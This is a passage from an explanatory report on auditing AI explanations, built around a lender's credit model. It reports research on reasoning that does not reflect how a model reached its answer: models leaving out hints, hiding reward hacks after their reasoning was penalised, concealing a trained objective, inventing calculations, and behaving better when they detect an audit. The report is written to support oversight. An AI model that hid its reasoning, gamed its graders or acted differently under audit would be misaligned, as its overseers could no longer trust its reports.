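Written reasoning seems more promising because the model produces it before the answer and can use it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets four conditions for such reasoning to be a faithful explanation. The steps must be relevant to the answer, the conclusion must depend on them, and the reasoning must be complete and sound. Soundness roughly means that the reasoning doesn't misdescribe the computation. The paper warns that a model could write plausible legal reasoning that hides a bias learned from its training data.

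Researchers often test completeness with hints:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so an auditor shouldn't take length as a sign of thoroughness.

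Anthropic also examined models that were rewarded in training for exploiting hints. These models relied on the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises Anthropic's conclusion that people who monitor written reasoning can catch some bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions with and without hints, and in 10,276 cases a model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. It found that the reasoning did so in 69.7% of these cases overall, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The number of parameters a model used had almost no relation to its result.

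The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

| What the prompt contained | Share of influenced answers in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| A claim that the model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key hidden in the question's data | 69.9% |
| The answer that the automatic grader expected | 77.7% |
| An answer from an illegally accessed database | 79.4% |

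The top two hints are the most worrying for a lender. A loan file might well contain a note about an earlier refusal or a loan officer's opinion, and these resemble the hints that models were least likely to acknowledge.

The percentages also depend on how researchers count. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a method that began with a keyword search gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, probably because the reasoning often mentioned the professor without treating the opinion as a reason for the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the difference. If a supplier reports that its model's reasoning is "75% faithful", an auditor should ask for the hints and the scoring rule.

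Which text the auditor receives also matters. Using a keyword search, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. An applicant who sees only the final answer would miss most of these mentions, and so would an auditor whose supplier withholds the reasoning.

### Does the reasoning affect the answer?

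*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the use of hint tests to measure faithfulness. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that a model can mention a hint that didn't influence it. For example, a loan officer's note might lead the model to weigh an applicant's debt more heavily and refuse the loan. Reasoning that discusses only the debt, and not the note, may still accurately describe the steps that led to the refusal.

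This is a fair objection to calling the reasoning false, but it won't reassure an auditor. If the officer writes such notes mainly about applicants from certain postcodes, the reasoning leaves out that pattern, which is what the auditor most needs to know.

Whether written reasoning is faithful also seems to depend on the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. It also cites findings that models can continue to write reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A model may be unable to solve a hard mathematical problem without intermediate steps, but it might decide on a loan immediately and then write three paragraphs that don't affect the decision. Results on difficult problems could therefore give lenders too much confidence in the reasoning a model writes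 about loans.

An auditor who can edit the reasoning can test whether it affects the model's decision. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning and lets the model continue from there. In the lender's case, the auditor could change "debt of 8" to "debt of 30" in the reasoning without changing the bank statements. If the model refuses the loan equally often with either figure, this part of the reasoning probably has little influence. But the model might also notice the error and correct it, so the auditor should read what the model writes next.

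*Position* (2026) describes another test that does not require editing the reasoning. The auditor changes the factors that the model called decisive and checks whether the decision changes as the reasoning implies. If the model attributes a refusal mainly to debt, a much lower debt should make refusal less likely. Suppose the refusal rate over 200 runs falls only from 60% to 58% when the auditor halves the debt, but falls to 45% when the auditor substitutes an unlisted postcode. The reasoning would then be a poor guide to the decision, even if every figure in it were correct.

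### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, solutions that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, was also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

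Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

- Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often terms related to hacking appeared.
- Features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement, even though the behaviour was probably getting worse. A perfect reader of the reasoning would have missed 112 out of 1,000 hacks at the start of training and 364 at the end.

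Google compared this with a similar run in which it had hidden the reasoning. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although it comes from one small run and other models may respond differently.

An outsider with only the finished model could not have made this comparison. An auditor who plans to rely on written reasoning should therefore ask the developer whether training ever scored or penalised that reasoning, even by mistake. Reasoning that was never penalised can still be incomplete, since the models in Anthropic's tests left out most hints even without a penalty.

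A model may also be able to change what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet. Auditors at that time might have trusted the model's reasoning too much.

### Evidence from inside the model

An auditor with white-box access can look inside the model for evidence that doesn't depend on the text it writes. The model's internal computations are difficult to use as evidence. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) points out that a model performs billions of computations for every word it writes. Individual neurons are hard to label because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

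Researchers therefore try to break the model's internal values down into features, which are patterns that often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 5". Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method that produced the addition example. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record its internal values.
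2. Train a second network to reproduce the work of the model's neurons with features, only a few of which are active at a time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, this network had 30 million features.
3. Read the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and give the feature a label.
4. For one particular prompt, trace which active features influenced each other and the output, and remove the weak connections.
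5. Suppress or strengthen the important features in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the trace predicts.

The last step, intervention, matters most for an audit because it tests the original model. A feature can be active without affecting the answer, and the trace comes from a substitute network that only approximates that model.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model answered a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The trace suggested that the model went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They had chosen the labels and groups of features before measuring the effects, which made it harder to fit their explanation to the result.

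The method can also distinguish between passages of reasoning that look equally serious by comparing them with the model's internal steps. For the square root of 0.64, the written and internal steps matched. But when the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, it claimed to use a calculator it didn't have, and the trace showed no sign of a real calculation.

In a third case, the user suggested a final answer of 4 to a problem that required multiplying a cosine by 5. The model worked backwards from 4 to a cosine of 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation. The researchers confirmed this by suppressing the features involved. When they also changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one.

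An auditor with only black-box access could also have tried different suggestions and would have found that the reasoning followed them. The internal analysis adds an account of how this happened. Such analysis would be more valuable when the auditor doesn't know which part of the input to vary. However, the researchers had a clear idea of what they might find, so their success doesn't show how well the method works without one.

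### How much the internal analysis covers

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, so the estimate doesn't mean they could explain a quarter of the model's behaviour. They also say they chose to publish cases that had worked.

The original method also left out attention, the part of a language model that moves information between positions in the text. The researchers could see that the model had used the suggested answer of 4, but not why it attended to the suggestion. A later post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a way to trace some of this and confirms several earlier guesses, but many questions about attention remain open.

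An explanation can be correct and still miss the main cause. Researchers studied a model that other scientists had trained to score highly on a flawed scoring system and to conceal that aim. A feature representing the scoring system's biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. One bias favoured poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the related features reduced the chance of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

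The same features played a smaller part in another bias, which favoured chocolate in recipes. Suppressing them changed the model's suggested soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables, but most of the bias came through other pathways. An auditor who stopped after finding the scoring-system features would have found a real cause but overestimated its importance.

The same could happen with the lender's model. Suppose an auditor finds a feature that responds to poor neighbourhoods, suppresses it, and sees refusals for applicants from listed postcodes fall from 60% to 52%. The feature then has some effect on refusals, but other features might carry the same information. So even if suppressing it had changed nothing, the auditor couldn't conclude that the model ignores neighbourhoods. The auditor should also suppress unrelated features by a similar amount, since any large disturbance might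 change the model's decisions.

### Use by banks and evaluators

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), two quantitative analysts at Barclays, apply the analysis of model internals to finance, where language models help with tasks such as sentiment analysis, regulatory compliance and investment advice. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal values down into features. They say that, to their knowledge, their work is the first of its kind, although *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) had already discussed applications to financial services.

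A bank might use a language model to label company news as good or bad for investors. A validator at the bank could look for the features behind a "bad" label and check whether they respond to losses and missed payments, or only to the name of a company that was often in trouble when the developer collected the training data. The validator could suppress the features for the name to find out how many labels depend on it.

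A bank can do this only if it has the model's parameters. Many banks use outside suppliers' closed models, which provide answers but no internal values. A bank could switch to a model with downloadable weights, but it would have to accept any difference in performance and couldn't assume that findings about one model apply to another. American banks also have little official guidance on this, because the regulators' 2026 document on model risk excludes generative AI.

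Evaluators who work inside AI companies are better placed because they may be able to compare a model's written reasoning with its internal features and the developer's training records. The Google run suggests that training records can be as important as the features, since they may show why the reasoning became less informative. Developers, including Google, now publish some of this evidence in their safety reports, but they still choose which runs to describe.

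### What an applicant can use and an auditor must confirm

A readable rationale is still useful to applicants. They can understand it without knowing how to read SHAP charts, and it can reveal factual mistakes that they are best placed to spot.

The auditor has to test the rationale's statements on many applications:

| Statement in the rationale | What the applicant can do | What the auditor should check |
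|---|---|---|
| "The applicant owes 12 thousand euros." | Compare the figure with their own records and correct it | How often the model misreads figures in a random sample of files |
| "The main reason for the refusal was debt." | Ask whether a lower debt would be enough before paying anything off | Whether the refusal rate falls when only the debt changes, over repeated runs |
| "The postcode played no part." | Ask for a review if they doubt it | Whether refusal rates differ between postcodes in otherwise identical applications, and whether suppressing features for neighbourhoods changes decisions |

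Repeated runs can also help explain why a model behaves as it does. *Why do models task game* studies models that look for ways to pass a task without doing what the user wanted. This behaviour might be a crude habit, a misunderstanding or an attempt to get points. In DeepSeek v4 Pro, it depended on the model's apparent beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability, and whether partial success earned points. A crude habit would probably not vary with all three.

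An auditor of the lender's model could use the same approach. If the model treats applicants from listed postcodes more fairly when the prompt mentions an audit, the auditor's results may not apply to ordinary applicants. The auditor should therefore include some test applications that look exactly like real ones.

The lender needs these tests too, because the Court of Justice requires it to explain the procedure "actually applied" to a person's data. If the lender copies the model's own explanation into a refusal letter and that explanation doesn't match the procedure, it may break the law without knowing it.

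## What policymakers and oversight boards need

A minister who decides whether lenders may use postcodes will probably never see a lender's model. Neither will a member of parliament who votes on a regulator's budget, or a board that gives a city permission to use fraud-detection software. These people decide on rules, budgets and permissions, often for many systems at once and without technical training, and they rely on findings that others have made. An auditor can rerun a test that looks odd, and a refused applicant can at least compare the lender's letter with their own bank statements. A minister can rarely do either, so a finding written for a minister should include:

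- which systems, people and period it covers
- how large the effect is and how uncertain
- how the system compares with the alternatives, such as a simpler model or human staff
- who bears the harm, and how many of them there are
- where to find the evidence, so that an adviser can check it

Auditors can easily leave out a comparison with the process a model replaced, because a standard may not require one. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 5% of good loan applicants and the standard allows 3%. The audit correctly reports a failure. But if loan officers used to refuse 8% of good applicants, a minister who bans the model and returns the decisions to them would increase wrongful refusals.

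### Experts or lay readers?

Researchers disagree about whether policymakers and oversight bodies are experts. *On Two XAI Cultures* (Jiang and Senge, 2021) counts regulatory officers and policymakers among the non-experts. Tomsett and colleagues group regulators with auditors and accident investigators, and IEEE 7001 treats certification agencies and lawyers as experts.

Jiang and Senge's "lay audience" is quite well educated. Its members typically have a degree and are comfortable with numbers, but lack the mathematics that AI specialists use. Jiang and Senge expect a compliance officer with degrees in accounting and law, for example, to understand a single decision tree without much help, but to need a lot of teaching before they can read a SHAP summary chart.

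The case study comes from an eight-month internship, ending in June 2021, at a US consumer lender. The lender's machine-learning team had built a model to approve or deny credit, and it had to satisfy the compliance and legal teams. Nobody on those two teams had a technical degree, and all but two members had postgraduate law degrees. They could all draw a bell curve and knew roughly what a standard deviation measures. They wanted the most statistically rigorous explanations they could follow, along with documentation, precise figures and tests on past data.

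In each round of development, they most often consulted:

- a table of approval rates by group
- a list of the model's inputs, and another that ranked them by importance
- simplified versions of technical explanations such as LIME and Shapley values
- a set of individual applications, some random and some in which human reviewers had overturned the decision

If the two teams objected to an input or a gap between groups, the machine-learning team changed the model and the review started again. Each side also learned from the other. The compliance and legal staff pointed out that some inputs common in machine-learning research, such as marital status, would break their industry's rules, and that using age was probably illegal.

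The disagreement over where these readers belong is partly about whether to classify people by what they know or by their job. Jiang and Senge use knowledge, while the other schemes mostly use jobs. A regulator's lawyer can have no expertise in SHAP charts and still need the same evidence as an examiner. Group approval rates suited the lender's staff because lawyers already use them to judge discrimination.

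Familiar measures can also hide problems. Jiang and Senge present a table with invented numbers in which a lender approves 7% of applicants in a baseline group and 6% in another, a ratio of 0.87 when calculated from the unrounded rates. Each group has more than a million applicants, so sampling error would be tiny. But the lender was not allowed to collect protected characteristics and had to infer them from outside data. Wrong guesses could make the gap look smaller or larger than it is, and the table gives no range for this error.

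Jiang and Senge call the deployment successful, but they did not test whether the compliance staff understood the material or would have noticed a planted fault. The team that wanted approval for its model also wrote the simplified explanations, so it had some of the same incentives as a lender under audit.

### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the work of the Dutch government and reports to parliament, concluded in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) that ministers needed to scrutinise complex algorithms better. The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the court developed one in consultation with many public bodies. Besides the model, the requirements cover matters such as who is responsible for an algorithm, how the organisation checks for bias, whether it has assessed the privacy consequences, and who has access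 to the data.

For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the court applied these requirements to algorithms in current use. It looked for a large impact on citizens or businesses, a high risk of irresponsible use, and a mixture of policy areas and techniques. Three of the nine met all the requirements:

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
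|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decides whether people are medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks benefit payments | Met all requirements |
| Enterprise Agency | Assesses businesses for COVID-19 support | Inadequate IT controls |
| Tax administration's benefits department | Awards housing benefits | Inadequate IT controls |
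| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Inadequate IT controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Several failures, including no check for bias |
| National Office for Identity Data | Judges the quality of passport photographs | Several failures, including no way to verify the algorithm independently |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether foreign nationals have already registered | Several failures, including no agreement with its supplier on responsibilities |

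A minister can act on most of these results without knowing how the algorithms work. However, the court deliberately looked for risky algorithms, so the finding that six out of nine failed doesn't mean that two thirds of all government algorithms would fail. A failure also doesn't prove that anyone was harmed. The court warned that the passport algorithm could lead to discrimination, but did not report that it had.

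The court also considered what happens when an agency stops using an algorithm. After the Social Insurance Bank switched off the one it used to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

Parliament received the full report on 18 May 2022. For citizens, the court made a short video about Sandra, who applies for housing benefit. It explains that an algorithm approves clear cases and an official reviews the others. The video mentions that careless use can put people's data at risk, but not that the housing benefit algorithm had just failed on IT controls. Sandra doesn't need to know this to apply, but it would matter to her if she worried about who can see her income.

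The State Secretary for Digitisation promised to work with the agencies on the problems and to report to parliament before the summer. But the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the reactions of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" and asked the responsible minister to step in.

Two years later, the court counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. According to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, and only 5% were in the official register. The audit had evidently not led agencies to check all their other systems, though these figures don't show whether the nine algorithms improved.

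Officials may also decline to act on an audit finding. In December 2021, Rotterdam's court of audit warned that the city's welfare-fraud model might be using gender and neighbourhood. A member of parliament asked the government about it. According to the Dutch magazine Compact, the interior minister decided against a national investigation, partly because municipalities are responsible for such inquiries. It would help if auditors named the body with the power to fix a problem.

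### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit with employee-like access to Anthropic, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. This matters to governments because faster progress leaves them less time to respond. Unlike the Dutch court, which could publish its reasons, METR had to withhold many of its own.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, together doing the work of two or three full-time employees, and conducted about fifteen interviews. They concluded that on well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and gradable results, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

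The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so a reader who relies only on the index can't tell whether the pace increased slightly or nearly tripled.

METR also had other evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic let METR publish a table of what it could and could not discuss. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned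 check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

Short versions of the finding soon lost some of the details:

- AP (2026), the news agency, summarised it as development "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without the restriction to well-specified tasks.
- Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares the past year with the twelve months before it, although METR's baseline is longer. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the project.
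- Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, labels the range of 1.3 to 3 a "CI", or confidence interval. METR had given it as a judgement, not as the result of a calculation.

None of these changes is large, but a policymaker might take the last one to mean that the uncertainty is purely statistical.

METR also criticised Anthropic's summary of the evidence. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators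 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. But by Cotra's account, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is a plausible cause of the increase. A reader of the public report could have concluded that the company was safely below that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

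Readers who learn only that a reviewer agreed with a conclusion can also miss the reviewer's doubts about the evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low. However, it found the report's evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

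Since outsiders can't check the redacted evidence, they have to judge how far to trust METR. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. These facts are useful but a poor substitute for the evidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. Officials could also read it in confidence, much as European authorities can see a trade secret that an applicant cannot. That would let a government check the finding without giving the details to Anthropic's competitors.

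### One finding for three readers

The lender's postcode deduction shows how to shorten a finding without making it false. Suppose a regulator has confirmed the earlier audit, and the refused applicant has complained. The regulator could write three versions:

| Reader | Text |
|---|---|
| Statistician | "We drew random samples of 1,000 of last year's applicants from each group. Approval rates were 62% in A and 55% in B, a gap of 7 points (95% interval 2.7 to 11.3). Rerunning the same model without the postcode deduction, with the threshold still at 20, reduced the gap by 5.5 points (3.9 to 7.1). The remaining gap was 1.5 points (−2.7 to 5.7). The data, code, model version and a list of all comparisons are attached." |
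| Minister | "Last year, this lender approved about 62 in 100 applicants from group A and 55 in 100 from group B. The true gap is probably between 3 and 11 in 100. Most of the gap in our sample came from a deduction for certain postcodes. The deduction alone cost about 65 in 1,000 group B applicants a loan, compared with 10 in 1,000 in group A. We do not know how many of them would have repaid, or whether other lenders do the same." |
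| Applicant | "You scored 14 points and needed 20. The lender took off 10 points because of your postcode. Without this deduction, you would have got the loan. You can ask the lender for a review." |

The minister may also want to know how many people this affects. If the lender had 20,000 applicants from group B last year, about 1,300 of them lost a loan because of the deduction. Allowing for sampling error, the number is probably between 1,000 and 1,600.

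The shorter versions leave out the method, but not the limits that could change a decision. Without the last sentence of the minister's version, for example, the minister might ban postcodes for all lenders on the evidence of one. An even shorter summary could easily go wrong:

- "Banning postcodes would close the gap." The audit only removed the deduction for past applicants, and the lender might respond to a ban by changing the rest of its model.
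- "The lender passes the four-fifths rule." This is true of the sample, but it hides the people who lost a loan because of where they live.
- "The lender refused you because you belong to group B." The model does not use ethnicity, and it would have approved the same applicant with an unlisted postcode.

Each version should also refer to the next longer one. The minister's adviser could then look up the intervals, and the applicant could show a consumer organisation how the regulator tested the model.

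### Training staff or hiring intermediaries

A ministry or oversight board can train staff to read technical findings, or hire people to explain them. Training seems most useful for questions that come up in every audit, such as whether a sample was random, what an interval means and how the system compares with the alternative. The staff in Jiang and Senge's study already understood much of this without technical degrees. Teaching every official to read SHAP charts or source code would take far longer, and most would rarely use those skills.

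Hiring specialists makes more sense for those tasks. But an intermediary decides what to leave out, and a reader who sees only the summary can't judge that choice. The risk is greatest when the intermediary works for the developer, as in the US lender's case. Independent specialists have incentives too. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

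An organisation that relies entirely on outsiders may also lose the ability to check their work. The Dutch passport office had outsourced its photo-checking algorithm and could not independently verify that the algorithm judged photographs correctly. An oversight board therefore probably needs at least one technically trained person of its own, who can read the full finding and compare it with the version the board will use.

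## Testing whether an explanation helps an auditor

Even a technically trained member of an oversight board has to decide which explanations are worth requesting from a company. Finding out whether readers like an explanation is fairly easy. Ease of reading matters a lot to an applicant who has been refused, but an auditor might find an explanation clear and satisfying and still approve a faulty model.

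### What to measure

A test with auditors should therefore record what they conclude and whether it is correct. Opinion surveys, such as the one by Liao and colleagues, can't provide this. For the lender's model, the main measures would be:

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Correct findings | How many faulty models the auditors flag |
| False alarms | How many sound models they flag |
| Cause named | Whether they identify the postcode deduction or blame something else |
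| Calibrated confidence | Whether the findings they hold with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time |
| Time | How long they need to reach a finding |

The cause matters because a correct verdict can still lead to the wrong remedy. If an auditor flags the lender's model but blames the weight it gives income, the lender could change that weight and keep the postcode list. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, give full marks only if an auditor describes a problem precisely enough that the proposed fix would solve it.

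A simple way to score an auditor's confidence is to take the probability they give that a model is faulty, subtract 1 if the model is faulty or 0 if it is sound, and square the result. Lower scores are better. An auditor who is 90% sure that a sound model is faulty scores 0.81, and one who is 60% sure scores 0.36. Answering "50%" every time scores 0.25, so a group that averages more than 0.25 has done worse than if its members had all answered "50%" without looking at the models.

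### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three ways to evaluate explanations. The examples on the right apply them to the lender.

| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts in the field | The real task, or part of it | Auditors search the lender's model for unfair treatment |
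| Human-grounded | Often lay people | A simplified task | Crowd workers read an explanation and predict whether the lender will approve an applicant |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A formal score | A program counts the inputs that an explanation mentions |

The levels of evaluation that don't use the real task are useful for developing a method, but somebody has to show that their results carry over to that task. For example, a program that scores explanations by counting inputs gives a short explanation a good score even if it leaves out the postcode. At the application-grounded level, Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the explanations with ones written by people. For the lender, this could be a memo from the statistician who built the model.

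Whether a task counts as simplified depends on the reader. One of Doshi-Velez and Kim's human-grounded tasks is to find a counterfactual, a change to the input that would change the model's output. This is only an exercise for an auditor, but an applicant who wants to reapply actually needs to do it.

Having readers predict a model's output is a popular way to test an explanation, but it is a weak substitute for having them audit the model. Suppose a reader learns the lender's formula and threshold but not the postcode deduction. The deduction changed only 75 decisions in the earlier sample of 2,000 applicants, so the reader would predict the other 1,925 (96%) correctly and still miss the fault.

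Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use a harder version of this test in *Would this change your answer?*, where the reader predicts how a change to the input will affect the model's behaviour. They acknowledge that good predictions aren't useful in themselves, because anyone who can query the model could make the change and see the result. They defend the test as a stand-in, with known answers, for the cases where people most need explanations, which are those where nothing else can check them. A method that fails the test probably shouldn't be trusted in those cases.

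Their results also suggest that the same explanation can help one reader and harm another. They trained language models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict that behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. If people react the same way, an explanation could pass a test on crowd workers but make experts worse at their job.

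### The planted-fault design

In a real audit, nobody has a list of the correct findings. Researchers get around this by putting a known fault into a model and checking whether auditors find it. A good experiment could go like this:

1. Choose a fault that matters in practice, and write down in advance what will count as finding it.
2. Build some models with the fault and some without it, as alike as possible in other respects.
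3. Check that the faulty models really have the fault and the sound ones don't.
4. Assign auditors at random to work with or without explanations. Both groups get the same tools otherwise.
5. Keep the fault secret, along with which models contain it.
6. Record each auditor's verdict, confidence, suspected cause and time.
7. Have someone score the answers without knowing which group they came from.

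Without sound models, an auditor could get a perfect score by flagging everything. The third step matters too, because training does not always plant the fault that researchers intended. If a model does not learn the fault, an auditor who approves it is right, but the researchers would count the approval as a mistake.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) use a good test of whether an image classifier has learned to rely on an irrelevant mark, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. They trained classifiers to rely on such marks. They then took images that a classifier had not assigned to the category linked with the mark, added the mark, and counted how many moved into that category. They called a classifier faulty if more than 85% moved. A sound classifier had to stay below 10% for every mark and every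 category.

### Ten faulty models and ten sound ones

Suppose a regulator builds ten credit models with a hidden postcode deduction and ten without one. One group of auditors gets explanations and the usual tools, and another gets only the tools. Each group gives one verdict on every model:

| | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models flagged | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
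| Sound models flagged | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The number of correct verdicts fell slightly with the explanations. The explanations appear to help if only the faulty models are counted, but they also led to three more false alarms.

Half of the models in this experiment are faulty. Faults may be rarer in practice, which would make false alarms matter more. Suppose one model in ten is faulty and the auditors check 1,000 models. With explanations, they would flag 80 of the 100 faulty models and 360 of the 900 sound ones, so 18% of their flags would be correct (80/440). Without explanations, they would flag 60 faulty models and 90 sound ones, so 40% of their flags would be correct (60/150).

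Explanations could still be worthwhile if following up a flag takes little work. They lead to 290 more flags and catch 20 more faulty models, or 14 to 15 extra investigations for each extra faulty model caught. A regulator that only has to rerun a test might accept this, but one that suspends a model as soon as an auditor flags it probably should not, since it would suspend 360 sound models instead of 90.

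The experiment is also far too small to support either conclusion. The two groups flagged faulty models 14 times in total, split 8 to 6. If explanations made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 63% of the time. For false alarms, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would occur about 30% of the time. If the groups' true rates of flagging faulty models were 60% and 80%, the regulator would need about 82 verdicts on faulty models from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

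### Professional auditors and expert systems in 1995

Some of the oldest experiments used real auditors. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1995 study by Swinney with 41 professional auditors of varying experience. The study concerned an expert system that the auditing industry used to evaluate how much a lender should hold in reserve for its loans.

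The auditors received information about a hypothetical audit and printouts of the system's conclusion and explanation, but did not operate the system themselves. The conclusion about the size of the reserve was either favourable or unfavourable. Swinney compared how far the system's explanations swayed the auditors' judgement with how far explanations they wrote themselves did. The concern was that a favourable conclusion would make auditors less sceptical and their audits less effective.

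This question is still worth asking because auditors today receive explanations from lenders who want them to be less sceptical. But the study measured agreement with the system, which is desirable only when the system is right.

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) reported an experiment with 20 practising auditors. A simulated expert system drew six conclusions about an imaginary medical products company. The auditors rated how much they believed each conclusion, read an explanation, and rated their belief again. They could choose an explanation of the steps the system had followed, the reasons for those steps, or its overall strategy.

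Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and the reasons for the steps changed the auditors' attitudes most. Ye and Johnson expect similar results in other fields where the stakes are high and judgements are hard to check. Greater acceptance could be a problem in such fields, though. An explanation that made auditors believe wrong conclusions as strongly as right ones would be dangerous in an audit, but it would still do well in this experiment.

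Reliance remains a common outcome in research on auditors. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) study how auditors use evidence from human specialists and from AI or other systems. They argue that more detail about a specialist's methods could make auditors more comfortable with the work or more critical of its assumptions. Either reaction could be correct, depending on how good the work is.

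### Finding faults in image classifiers

Later experiments used models with known faults, so researchers could tell whether people were right. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs, the breed the model predicted for each, and heat maps from feature attribution methods. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

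One model was sound and the others had various faults. These are some of the median ratings, with a separate column for each attribution method:
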